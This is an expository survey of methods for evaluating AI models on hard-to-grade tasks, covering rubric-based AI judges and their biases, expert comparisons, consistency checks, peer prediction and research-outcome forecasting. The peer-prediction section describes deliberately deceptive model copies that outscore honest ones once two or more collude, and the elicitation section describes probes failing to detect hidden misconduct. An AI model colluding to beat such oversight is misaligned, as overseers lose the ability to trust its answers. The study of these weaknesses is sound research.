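The second version came out in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in another, a thorough programmer would find and fix both without being told.

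Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on both versions, with 54.6% on the previous one and 45.5% on the new one. GPT-6 Astra fell by a similar amount, from 53.3% to 42.8%, while the other six models fell by between 19 and 27 points. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models so grew from 11 points to 28, which Cognition presents as a clearer separation between levels of ability.

The wider gap makes it easier to rank these models, but we can't tell how much of it comes from stricter standards, because the new tasks are also bigger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. The standards also still depend on individual judgement. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, so a second maintainer might well choose different blockers.

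### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

Experts who compare two pieces of work directly don't have to write down their standards, and they can reward strengths that nobody thought to put on a list. OpenAI's GDPval uses this method for economically valuable professional tasks. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, so they can't mark a piece down because a machine produced it. In late October 2026, the news site EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had given no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark offers no direct comparison between that model and professionals.

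When graders compare a model's work with a professional's, a 50% win rate can mean either that the two are equally good or that the graders cannot tell good work from bad. Win rates are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how often the graders agree. Baig and colleagues compared AI-written research proposals with paraphrased human ones, and the AI proposals won about 50% of the time. The graders also agreed with each other only about 50% of the time, and the researchers attributed the result mostly to noise.

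In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered the best two of 40 AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program. The selectors did not notice that a model had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals are a very small sample, but the selectors' choices had real consequences, and the gap between the two results is a reason not to judge a model by its best output.

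In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and judged the results against the fixed standard Epoch sets for its employees instead of against a rival piece of work. None of the models met the standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A model can lead a ranking built from benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer wants.

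### Why benchmarks contain so few fuzzy tasks

Expert judgement takes a lot of time. In TASTE, each researcher spent about half an hour on every set of three proposals, including the discussion. With four researchers for each of the 45 sets, that comes to about 90 hours for 92 usable pairs. The first version of FrontierCode had 150 tasks, and at 40 hours per task, its authors spent at least 6,000 hours on them. Most benchmark designers have far less expert time and choose tasks that a program can grade.

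Benchmarks that rely on automatically graded tasks probably make models look more capable than they are. Developers can most easily train models on these tasks, so models have had the most practice at them, and a model can often check its own progress as it works. Models do seem to do worse when people grade their work by hand, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

Engineers could collect fuzzier tasks during their normal work. Before starting a job, an engineer would save a copy of the code and write a short note about the goal. Afterward, an AI model would expand the note into full instructions for a separate AI agent and draft criteria for judging the result. The engineer would check both. The agent would then attempt the same job from the saved copy, and the engineer would decide whether its work could have replaced their own.

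Grading is quick here because the engineer has just solved the problem and knows where the difficulties were. A new reviewer would first have to understand the code. Grading would hopefully take less than 5% of the time needed to do the task and prepare its criteria, or about half an hour for a ten-hour job. Obvious failures would take even less, leaving more time for borderline cases. If the AI judge's grades turned out to match the engineer's, later models could take the same test with almost no human work.

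However, the engineer may prefer the solution they just wrote, even if another is equally good. They also cannot yet know how much trouble either version will cause over the next two years. Some work, such as a strategy document or open-ended research, is difficult to grade even for the person who did it. Benchmark designers may be able to test the skills this work requires indirectly, by setting an ambitious goal with a result they can check. For example, an agent with weeks of possible experiments but only a few days of computing time has to choose which to run, and poor choices should make the result worse.

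## Rubrics and AI judges checked against experts

FrontierCode's maintainers wrote their requirements as a *rubric*, a list of criteria that automated tests and an AI judge could apply to any model's code. Experts can write rubrics for health advice too, but no automated test can check such advice. The AI judge has to do all the checking, so researchers need to find out whether doctors would agree with its judgments.

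### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric replaces one large question, whether the answer is good, with several smaller ones, such as whether it mentions a particular warning sign. Each criterion carries a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the formula for HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025:

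score = points for the criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose someone asks what to take for a headache, and a doctor writes four criteria for the answer.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable painkiller, such as paracetamol | +5 | Met | Met |
| Says to get urgent help for a sudden, severe headache | +8 | Met | Met |
| Warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol | +7 | Met | Not met |
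| Recommends antibiotics | −6 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 20/20 = 100% | 13/20 = 65% |

Answer A tells the user to take 5,000 mg of paracetamol at once, which is more than an adult should take in a day. Answer B gives a safe dose but leaves out the warning about cold remedies. The judge has marked every criterion correctly, but the dangerous answer still scores 35 points higher because the doctor did not think to include a criterion for the dose.

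The doctor could add a broad criterion, such as "contains no medical errors", but the judge would have to find the error without help from the rubric. A 10-point penalty for an unsafe dose would be easier to apply. Answer A would then score (20 − 10)/20 = 50%, which is still too high for advice that could kill someone. When a formula just adds up points, an answer can make up for a serious mistake by doing well on everything else. FrontierCode's blockers prevent this by reducing the whole score to zero.

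Experts can review criteria drafted by a model instead of writing them all from scratch. To adapt 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft new versions of the criteria, and specialist physicians accepted, replaced or rewrote them. The specialists accepted 81% of the drafts and rewrote 4% of the criteria themselves. The model was reliable at routine changes such as replacing a foreign emergency number, but choosing the weights and restructuring criteria required a specialist's judgement.

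### How HealthBench checked its judge

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to the user's situation and whether the answer follows instructions.

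OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench and compared its verdicts with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data behind this check. Of the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench, 186 gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

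The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses *macro F1*. An F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the cases that belong in a category and puts few others there. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so both categories count equally. A judge that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44.

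GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on 3,000 random examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 when physicians were scored against each other. This suggests that the judge is about as reliable as a single physician, though a careful panel could do better. If physicians disagreed with each other 22.5% of the time and everyone's mistakes were independent, each physician would be right about 87% of the time, and so would a judge that agreed with them as often as they agreed with each other.

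All 60,896 verdicts in the check concern only 34 criteria, which apply to many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation, and GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at judging those.

Better test questions might make physicians agree more often. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation, and replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would have helped even less.

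Two AI judges can both pass a check against experts and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on training medical models, reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B as a judge, compared with 0.672 for physicians. But when the researchers used Gemma to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.4 points lower on the shared criteria than in OpenAI's published results, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the full benchmark, it scored higher than in OpenAI's results, even though the researchers had let it reason less. No single correction could therefore make the two sets of scores comparable, so the researchers compare models only when the same judge has graded them.

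### Errors the rubric does not list

A judge that marked every criterion correctly would still pass the paracetamol answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss such errors. They collected OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model, which did not see the rubrics, make copies with one added error each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

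The original and the flawed copy most often got the same score. With ties counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wrong doses were among the errors rubrics missed most often, although the clinicians strongly agreed that dosing errors mattered. Criteria written for a particular question did better than general ones, but only when they mentioned the fact the error had altered.

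Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added a criterion for each type of error, and the judge then caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments. This made the task easier than it would be in practice, because the criteria specified what kind of error to look for. The judge also often marked real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

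The other remedy, which needed no list of likely errors, was a program that split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each. In 380 cases where the rubric had given both versions the same score, the program flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been real errors, but a doctor would have to check all of them.

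### Comparing whole pieces of work

An AI judge can also compare two pieces of work without a list of criteria. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared a model's work with a professional's, and each comparison took more than an hour. The team therefore trained a version of GPT-5 to make these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures give half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other picks a winner.

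Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, so the 5-point difference is substantial. The experts are 20.8 points above chance and the automated grader 15.7, about three quarters as far. The grader agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. The experts also agreed with each other less on capable models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. Agreement is therefore lowest on the models that researchers most want to measure. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, some because the grader had no internet access or could run only Python. OpenAI still recommends using human experts.

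*Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects an agreement rate for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated chance-corrected agreement (κ) for 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. A judge with 85% agreement had a κ of about 0.48. Chance cannot explain the whole drop, because 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.7 if two graders agreed half the time by chance. Much of the difference probably comes from pairs that people considered tied, which the agreement rate leaves out and κ presumably includes.

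### Teaching a judge the experts' standards

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI judge for a new subject needs to learn how experts reason, and that asking a capable model to grade the work is not enough. The researchers first interviewed senior experts about example answers and turned the experts' explanations into written standards. Other experts labelled answers by these standards, and the researchers revised any standard that caused persistent disagreement. They then adjusted the AI judge until it matched the labels, without changing the standards to suit it.

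The method was tested on how AI models report the news. One judge sorted the sources a model cited into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and marked those under state control. On about 150 new sources, its F1 against the labels the experts agreed on was 0.81 for the type and 0.97 for state control. Another judge labeled whether an answer was politically neutral and reached 0.86.

For comparison, the researchers asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build their own judges of source quality from a short description of the task. The expert-guided judge also ran on Claude Code.

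| Comparison with the experts | Expert-guided judge | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detecting bad sources (κ) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on a 100-point scale | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The expert-guided judge did much better on every measure, although a correlation of 0.37 on whole answers is still modest. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that better prompts cannot close the gap, but they hardly tested this. The coding agents saw no expert labels and revised their judges only once. Nobody told the agents what the experts counted as a bad source, so they may have lost points for using a different definition. A better test would give an ordinary model the written standards and measure how much the gap closed. If it mostly closed, developers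 could skip the more laborious work of adjusting the judge to expert labels.

### Measured biases and their remedies

Researchers test whether a judge's mistakes favour some answers over others by changing something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes.

The best-known bias is that the order of the answers affects the verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the two answers in each pair and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was 37 and 21 per 100 pairs for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026. They also tested eight *typed decision models*, a cheaper kind of judge that returns only a probability for each option. All eight still had the bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order.

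The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge in both orders and call it a tie if it picks different winners. This doubles the number of judge calls and can discard a lot of evidence. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of older open-weight models, found that 55% of verdicts reversed when the answers changed places. Repeating the question in the same order does not reveal the bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the two judges with the strongest order bias were also extremely consistent when they saw the same pair again in the same order.

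Length and style are harder to separate from quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates them by creating pairs of answers that differ only in length or formatting, which an unbiased judge should call ties. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for headings, lists and bold text |
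|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Newer judges may have the opposite length bias. All five of the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study marked down a better answer after the researchers padded it, even though they were instructed to ignore length. This may not be entirely a fault, since many readers would also prefer the unpadded answer. The benchmark AlpacaEval statistically adjusts its win rates for length. Because judges now differ in which length they prefer, researchers need to measure the bias of the judge they use.

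The judges preferred formatted answers more strongly than people did. On 30 of the pairs, two human graders chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Soumik asked judges to score several criteria and reason step by step, with the answers shown in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gains could have come from better judgement in general, so they don't show that the preference for formatting went away. Putting all answers into the same format before judging would address that preference more directly.

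Tone can affect verdicts even more. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and ordinary 2026 judges had a similar bias. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. A Qwen judge might choose Qwen's answers because it is biased or because they are better. Awuni and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing how judges from different families treated the same answers. Each of the four families they tested got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other families' judges. Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points. A simpler calculation, which compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families,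 had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

Rubrics do not remove judges' bias towards their own output, even when the criteria are objective. Pombal and colleagues had models judge whether code passed particular tests, and ran the tests to check their answers. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when code failed a test, it was about 20 times more likely to miss the failure in its own code than in code from unrelated models. On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger on criteria that penalise mistakes or concern communication than on criteria about accuracy.

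A panel of judges from several model families reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues found that including accurate judges helped more than including a variety of families. Awuni and colleagues compared panels with different members against one that represented all four families equally, and found that the choice of panel changed the winner or produced a tie in 18.5% of comparisons.

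### What agreement with experts establishes

An AI judge that agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other can replace one of them on outputs like those they graded, but it may do much worse on a different task. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

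A rubric may also stop working in a new setting. Hisada and colleagues had the same judge grade the same answers with a direct Japanese translation of HealthBench's criteria and with their adapted version. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when the judge repeated its grading. One original criterion penalised a statement about a cough syrup that was true of the Japanese product. The two versions still ranked 18 models in a similar order, so a ranking can stay stable even when many verdicts are wrong.

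An AI judge's agreement with experts also cannot show that the experts are right, since the judge may share their mistakes. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels. In their method, a senior expert settles disagreements, so a judge could match every label without flagging any question as open.

New models are especially likely to produce outputs unlike the ones experts checked. Experts can grade a fresh sample from each new model, but this brings back some of the work that the judge was supposed to save.

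## Measures that need no full answer key

Researchers who cannot have experts grade every new model may still be able to get partial evidence of whether its answers are right. A heart specialist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may be sure that the heart isn't the cause. A reader with no medical training can notice when a model contradicts itself. Researchers can also compare several models' answers, or wait to see which answers turn out to be right.

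### Ruling out wrong answers

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure accuracy with specialists who each know only one field. Suppose a model has to say whether a patient's chest pain comes from the heart, the lungs, the stomach or the muscles. For each patient, the researchers pick one of four specialists at random and ask only whether the cause lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the full answer; otherwise, they can rule out one option and check whether the model chose it.

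Let K be the number of options and A the model's accuracy. A model that is right never chooses the ruled-out option. A model that is wrong has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that it is the one the specialist ruled out. The model therefore chooses the ruled-out option at the rate

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and solving for accuracy gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)·r

With four options and a rate of 10%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%, even though nobody has labeled the right answer to any of these questions.

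Exclusions require a larger sample than full answers. Matching the precision of n full answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, which is about 386 for every 100 full answers in the example. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it would be 7,100. Yin and colleagues had this problem on a 16-option test in which a model had to identify a Japanese company's industry from its financial report. Their estimate from exclusions alone had a standard error of about 16 points. They recommend combining it with an estimate from whatever full answers the specialists can give, and giving more weight to the more precise of the two.

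The formula also assumes that the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this. If specialists could choose which option to exclude, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong one, which the model would rarely choose. If the model chose it only 2% of the time, the formula would put its accuracy at 94% instead of 70%. The specialists must also be right. If 5% of their exclusions ruled out the correct answer, the estimate would fall from 70% to 61%.

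The formula worked as expected in tests. On questions from US medical licensing exams, it used 300 exclusions to estimate GPT-5-nano's accuracy at 92.7% on average, the same as the full answer key gave. But the researchers generated the exclusions from the answer key, so these tests confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliably real specialists can rule out answers.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise a model's work, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. This is encouraging, although they tried two versions of the score and reported the better one.

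The method needs a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is right. Some open-ended problems can be put in this form. For example, when an online service fails, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether their component is at fault. A medical diagnosis also fits, but research proposals and most other health advice don't.

### Contradictions

Suppose a model tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together, and later tells the same patient never to combine them. Anyone can tell that one of these answers is wrong, even without knowing which. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using such contradictions to test models that are better than people at a task. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the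 researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

A model's contradictions set a lower limit on its error rate. Suppose researchers ask a model many yes-or-no questions, each in a positive and a negative form, and it contradicts itself on 20% of the pairs. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of all its answers are wrong. In each of the other pairs, both answers may be right or both may be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

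This makes consistency a poor measure of progress. If a new version of the model contradicts itself on only 5% of pairs, its error rate could be as low as 2.5%, but the model may also have become more consistent in its mistakes.

Later studies often build a consistency check into another test. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two ways to continue a programming or research project. To guard against order bias, they presented each pair of options in both orders and gave credit only if the model was right both times. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always picks the first option scores zero.

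### Agreement between models

When several models answer separately and agree, they are either right or have made the same mistake. Majority voting is the simplest way to use this agreement, but it doesn't work for long written answers, which are rarely identical. *Peer prediction*, a method first developed for surveys and crowdsourcing, rewards an answer for how much it helps to predict the other answers. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a made-up answer is little help in predicting the others.

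Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the method to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which can be much weaker, acts as a predictor. It estimates how likely model B's answer is, then reads model A's answer and estimates again. Model A's score is

log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

If reading A's answer raises the estimate from 1% to 4%, A scores log 4, or about 1.4. If the estimate falls to 0.5%, A scores about −0.7. The researchers add up these scores over all pairs of models, without needing to know the right answer.

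Honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning no model can raise its expected score by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all the models have the same prior beliefs about one another's answers, but a second theorem shows that the result holds approximately when beliefs differ, as long as there are enough participants and predictors.

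To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to favour answers with high peer prediction scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost, and did better than when an AI judge with 7 billion parameters chose the answers. The researchers suggest that a weak predictor works well because it can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

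A larger predictor can do much worse. The table shows how strongly three kinds of score correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Score | Predictor or judge with 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AI judge | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are always low when each answer is either right or wrong. That doesn't explain the negative correlations, where the largest predictor tended to give wrong answers higher scores. They recommend choosing a predictor by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. But the best predictor on those tasks may not be the best on a task without an answer key.

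The method also worked best in subjects where answer keys are easiest to find. The correlation between models' average peer prediction scores and their accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The most serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only a model that lies alone. In one experiment with four copies of the same model, the researchers told some copies to deceive. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or more were deceptive, deception scored better. With a much smaller predictor, honesty still scored better when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Real models might cause this problem without colluding, since models trained on similar text can pick up the same misconception.

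### Coherence within one model

A model may have knowledge that its answers don't show, as with GPT-3's health advice. Unsupervised elicitation is meant to draw out this knowledge by searching for a set of judgements that are consistent with one another.

One of them, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), dates from 2022. It takes a statement such as "aspirin thins the blood" and produces two versions, one labelled true and the other labelled false. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, gives each version a probability of being correct. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

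(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is needed because a probe could make the first term zero by answering 50% to everything. *Internal coherence maximization*, a newer method, labels a whole set of statements so that the labels don't contradict each other and the model can predict each one from the rest. On small training sets, models trained on these labels have done as well as models trained on correct labels.

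But other properties are coherent in this way too. If a prompt mentions a character called Alice, "Alice agrees with this" is also true of exactly one of two opposite claims. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion can satisfy CCS just as well as one that tracks the truth.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2026) argues that the usual benchmarks hide this problem. These benchmarks rarely contain a property more salient to the model than truth, they have about as many true examples as false ones, and every question has an answer. The researchers built data sets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, several other unsupervised methods, and *easy-to-hard* training, in which a probe learns from labelled easy examples in the hope that it will also work on hard ones. Here the easy examples were statements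 about which of two numbers is larger.

The researchers first took pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a misleading feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers then asked whether real political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

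The next tests used unbalanced training data. In one, the task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, and either 99% or all of the training examples were safe, as they might be in practice. Methods were scored on how often they ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, which guessing achieves 50% of the time. No unsupervised method exceeded 75%. Easy-to-hard training reached 87% with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 67% with one of 8 billion. On the maths problems, CCS did at least as well as usual when every training example was wrong, but considerably worse when every example was right.

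The third data set mixed maths solutions with political claims about what people ought to do, which have no factual answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but all were about as confident on the political claims as on the maths. One labelled every liberal claim correct.

The two hopes in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* were to combine many unsupervised probes, in case at least one had found the truth, and to add easy labelled examples to unsupervised training. Both sometimes helped, but the paper concludes that no method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, even though the unsupervised probes had some help from the correct labels. CCS can separate statements into two groups but can't tell which group is true, so the researchers used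 the labels to decide.

These results come from Llama 3.1 models, which are weak by 2026 standards, and the researchers did not test methods that retrain the whole model. Some of the data is also artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. Newer models or methods might do better, but this would be hard to check on a task without labels, because a probe that had learned political leaning instead of truth would still produce confident, coherent labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method didn't work, people might not find out until it failed catastrophically.

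### Waiting for the outcome

Some fuzzy judgements can be checked clearly later. For example, nobody can say for certain which of two research ideas will work better until somebody has tried both. To avoid waiting, researchers can test the model on finished work it has not seen. *ForeSci* (2026) describes the usual design, in which researchers choose a cut-off date, give the model only the literature published before it, and keep later papers as the hidden answer.

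In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas had won on more benchmarks. Each pair of ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, came from a paper that had compared them. The researchers trained the model on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea newer than the model's training data.

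Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. The researchers call this no better than random guessing, but it probably reflects more ability than that, because they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the ideas swapped places. A model that made a new random guess each time would have scored only 25%.

Twenty-five specialists also predicted the outcomes of 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the trained system on 29. The sample is small, but the specialists did no better than chance. Individual votes matched the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five people had tossed coins.

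Published papers are a biased sample, because authors seldom write up a new method that loses to the old one. The best test in the study therefore used unpublished ideas. Other researchers had already carried out 35 of them, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Outcomes are the most convincing ground truth available for this task, but it took about 3,600 hours of work to produce just 33 test questions.

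Public leaderboards are an easier source to use. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used them to build 11,488 pairs of research ideas. A small model trained on most of the pairs reached 77% accuracy on the rest, compared with 61% for GPT-5. The main test covered the same years as the training pairs, so some of the results may already have been in the models' pretraining data. Mule and colleagues therefore added a test based on papers from 2024 onwards and report that the skill carried over to those papers.

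A model may easily guess a result it has never seen. *BioStudyBench* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-6 Sol saw only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers, all published after its training data ended. The findings were largely predictable from the questions. A high score on such papers may mostly show that studies tend to confirm what people expect.

It also matters whether a model's confidence indicates which of its predictions to trust. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and their accuracy was about 20% regardless of how confident they were. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. A laboratory could use the experts' predictions, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip.

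*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) recommends a stricter design in which researchers record the model and its forecasts before the target papers exist. This would reduce the risk that the model had already seen the answers, but researchers would again have to wait for the papers to appear.

### Trying the rejected ideas

Finished research shows how the ideas people tried turned out, but little about the ones they rejected, so it can't show whether they chose well. To address this, Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had AI models propose 415 small experiments and a separate system attempt all of them, including those the models had ranked last. The models forecast success better than a simple base rate did. Their first choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks did, but there was no clear evidence that they beat picking the experiment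 the model had written down first. Running the experiments showed which ones worked, but other AI models had to judge which were valuable.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a series of choices by the result it achieves. A model designs experiments to improve the result on an AI research task, and a coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. If a human expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier across the tasks was 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best human attempt at each task.

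The study also shows that a seemingly minor choice of measure can greatly change the apparent rate of progress. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the same runs, their final results relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. Both figures come from experiments with quick, clear results on problems the researchers had chosen, so they don't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

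Choices are harder to judge when their consequences take longer to appear. Pan and colleagues took 502 decisions from records of AI agents at work and used the later part of each record to determine which option was better. The best model chose correctly in both presentation orders for 59.7% of decisions. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 62.3% when the decisive evidence was already visible and 21.0%, no better than guessing, when it appeared only after considerable further work. More reasoning did not help. To get reliable labels, Pan and colleagues dropped any decision on which their AI judges disagreed with the label after reading the full record, so the test excludes choices that remained debatable in hindsight.

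A finished paper can also serve as the answer to the more open question of which experiments to run next. *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that shows a model the main finding of a safety paper and asks it to propose the remaining experiments. With 64 proposals each, seven models together recovered all eight hidden claims of one paper but only two of the seven in another. The low score may not mean that the models planned badly, because a good experiment earned no credit if it wasn't in the paper. For this reason, one commenter found it hard to grade models on papers whose authors could have justified going in many directions.

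In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. The authors could recognise a good approach that differed from their own, but this measure still relies on expert judgement and was tried on only two cases.

### Judgements that never get an outcome

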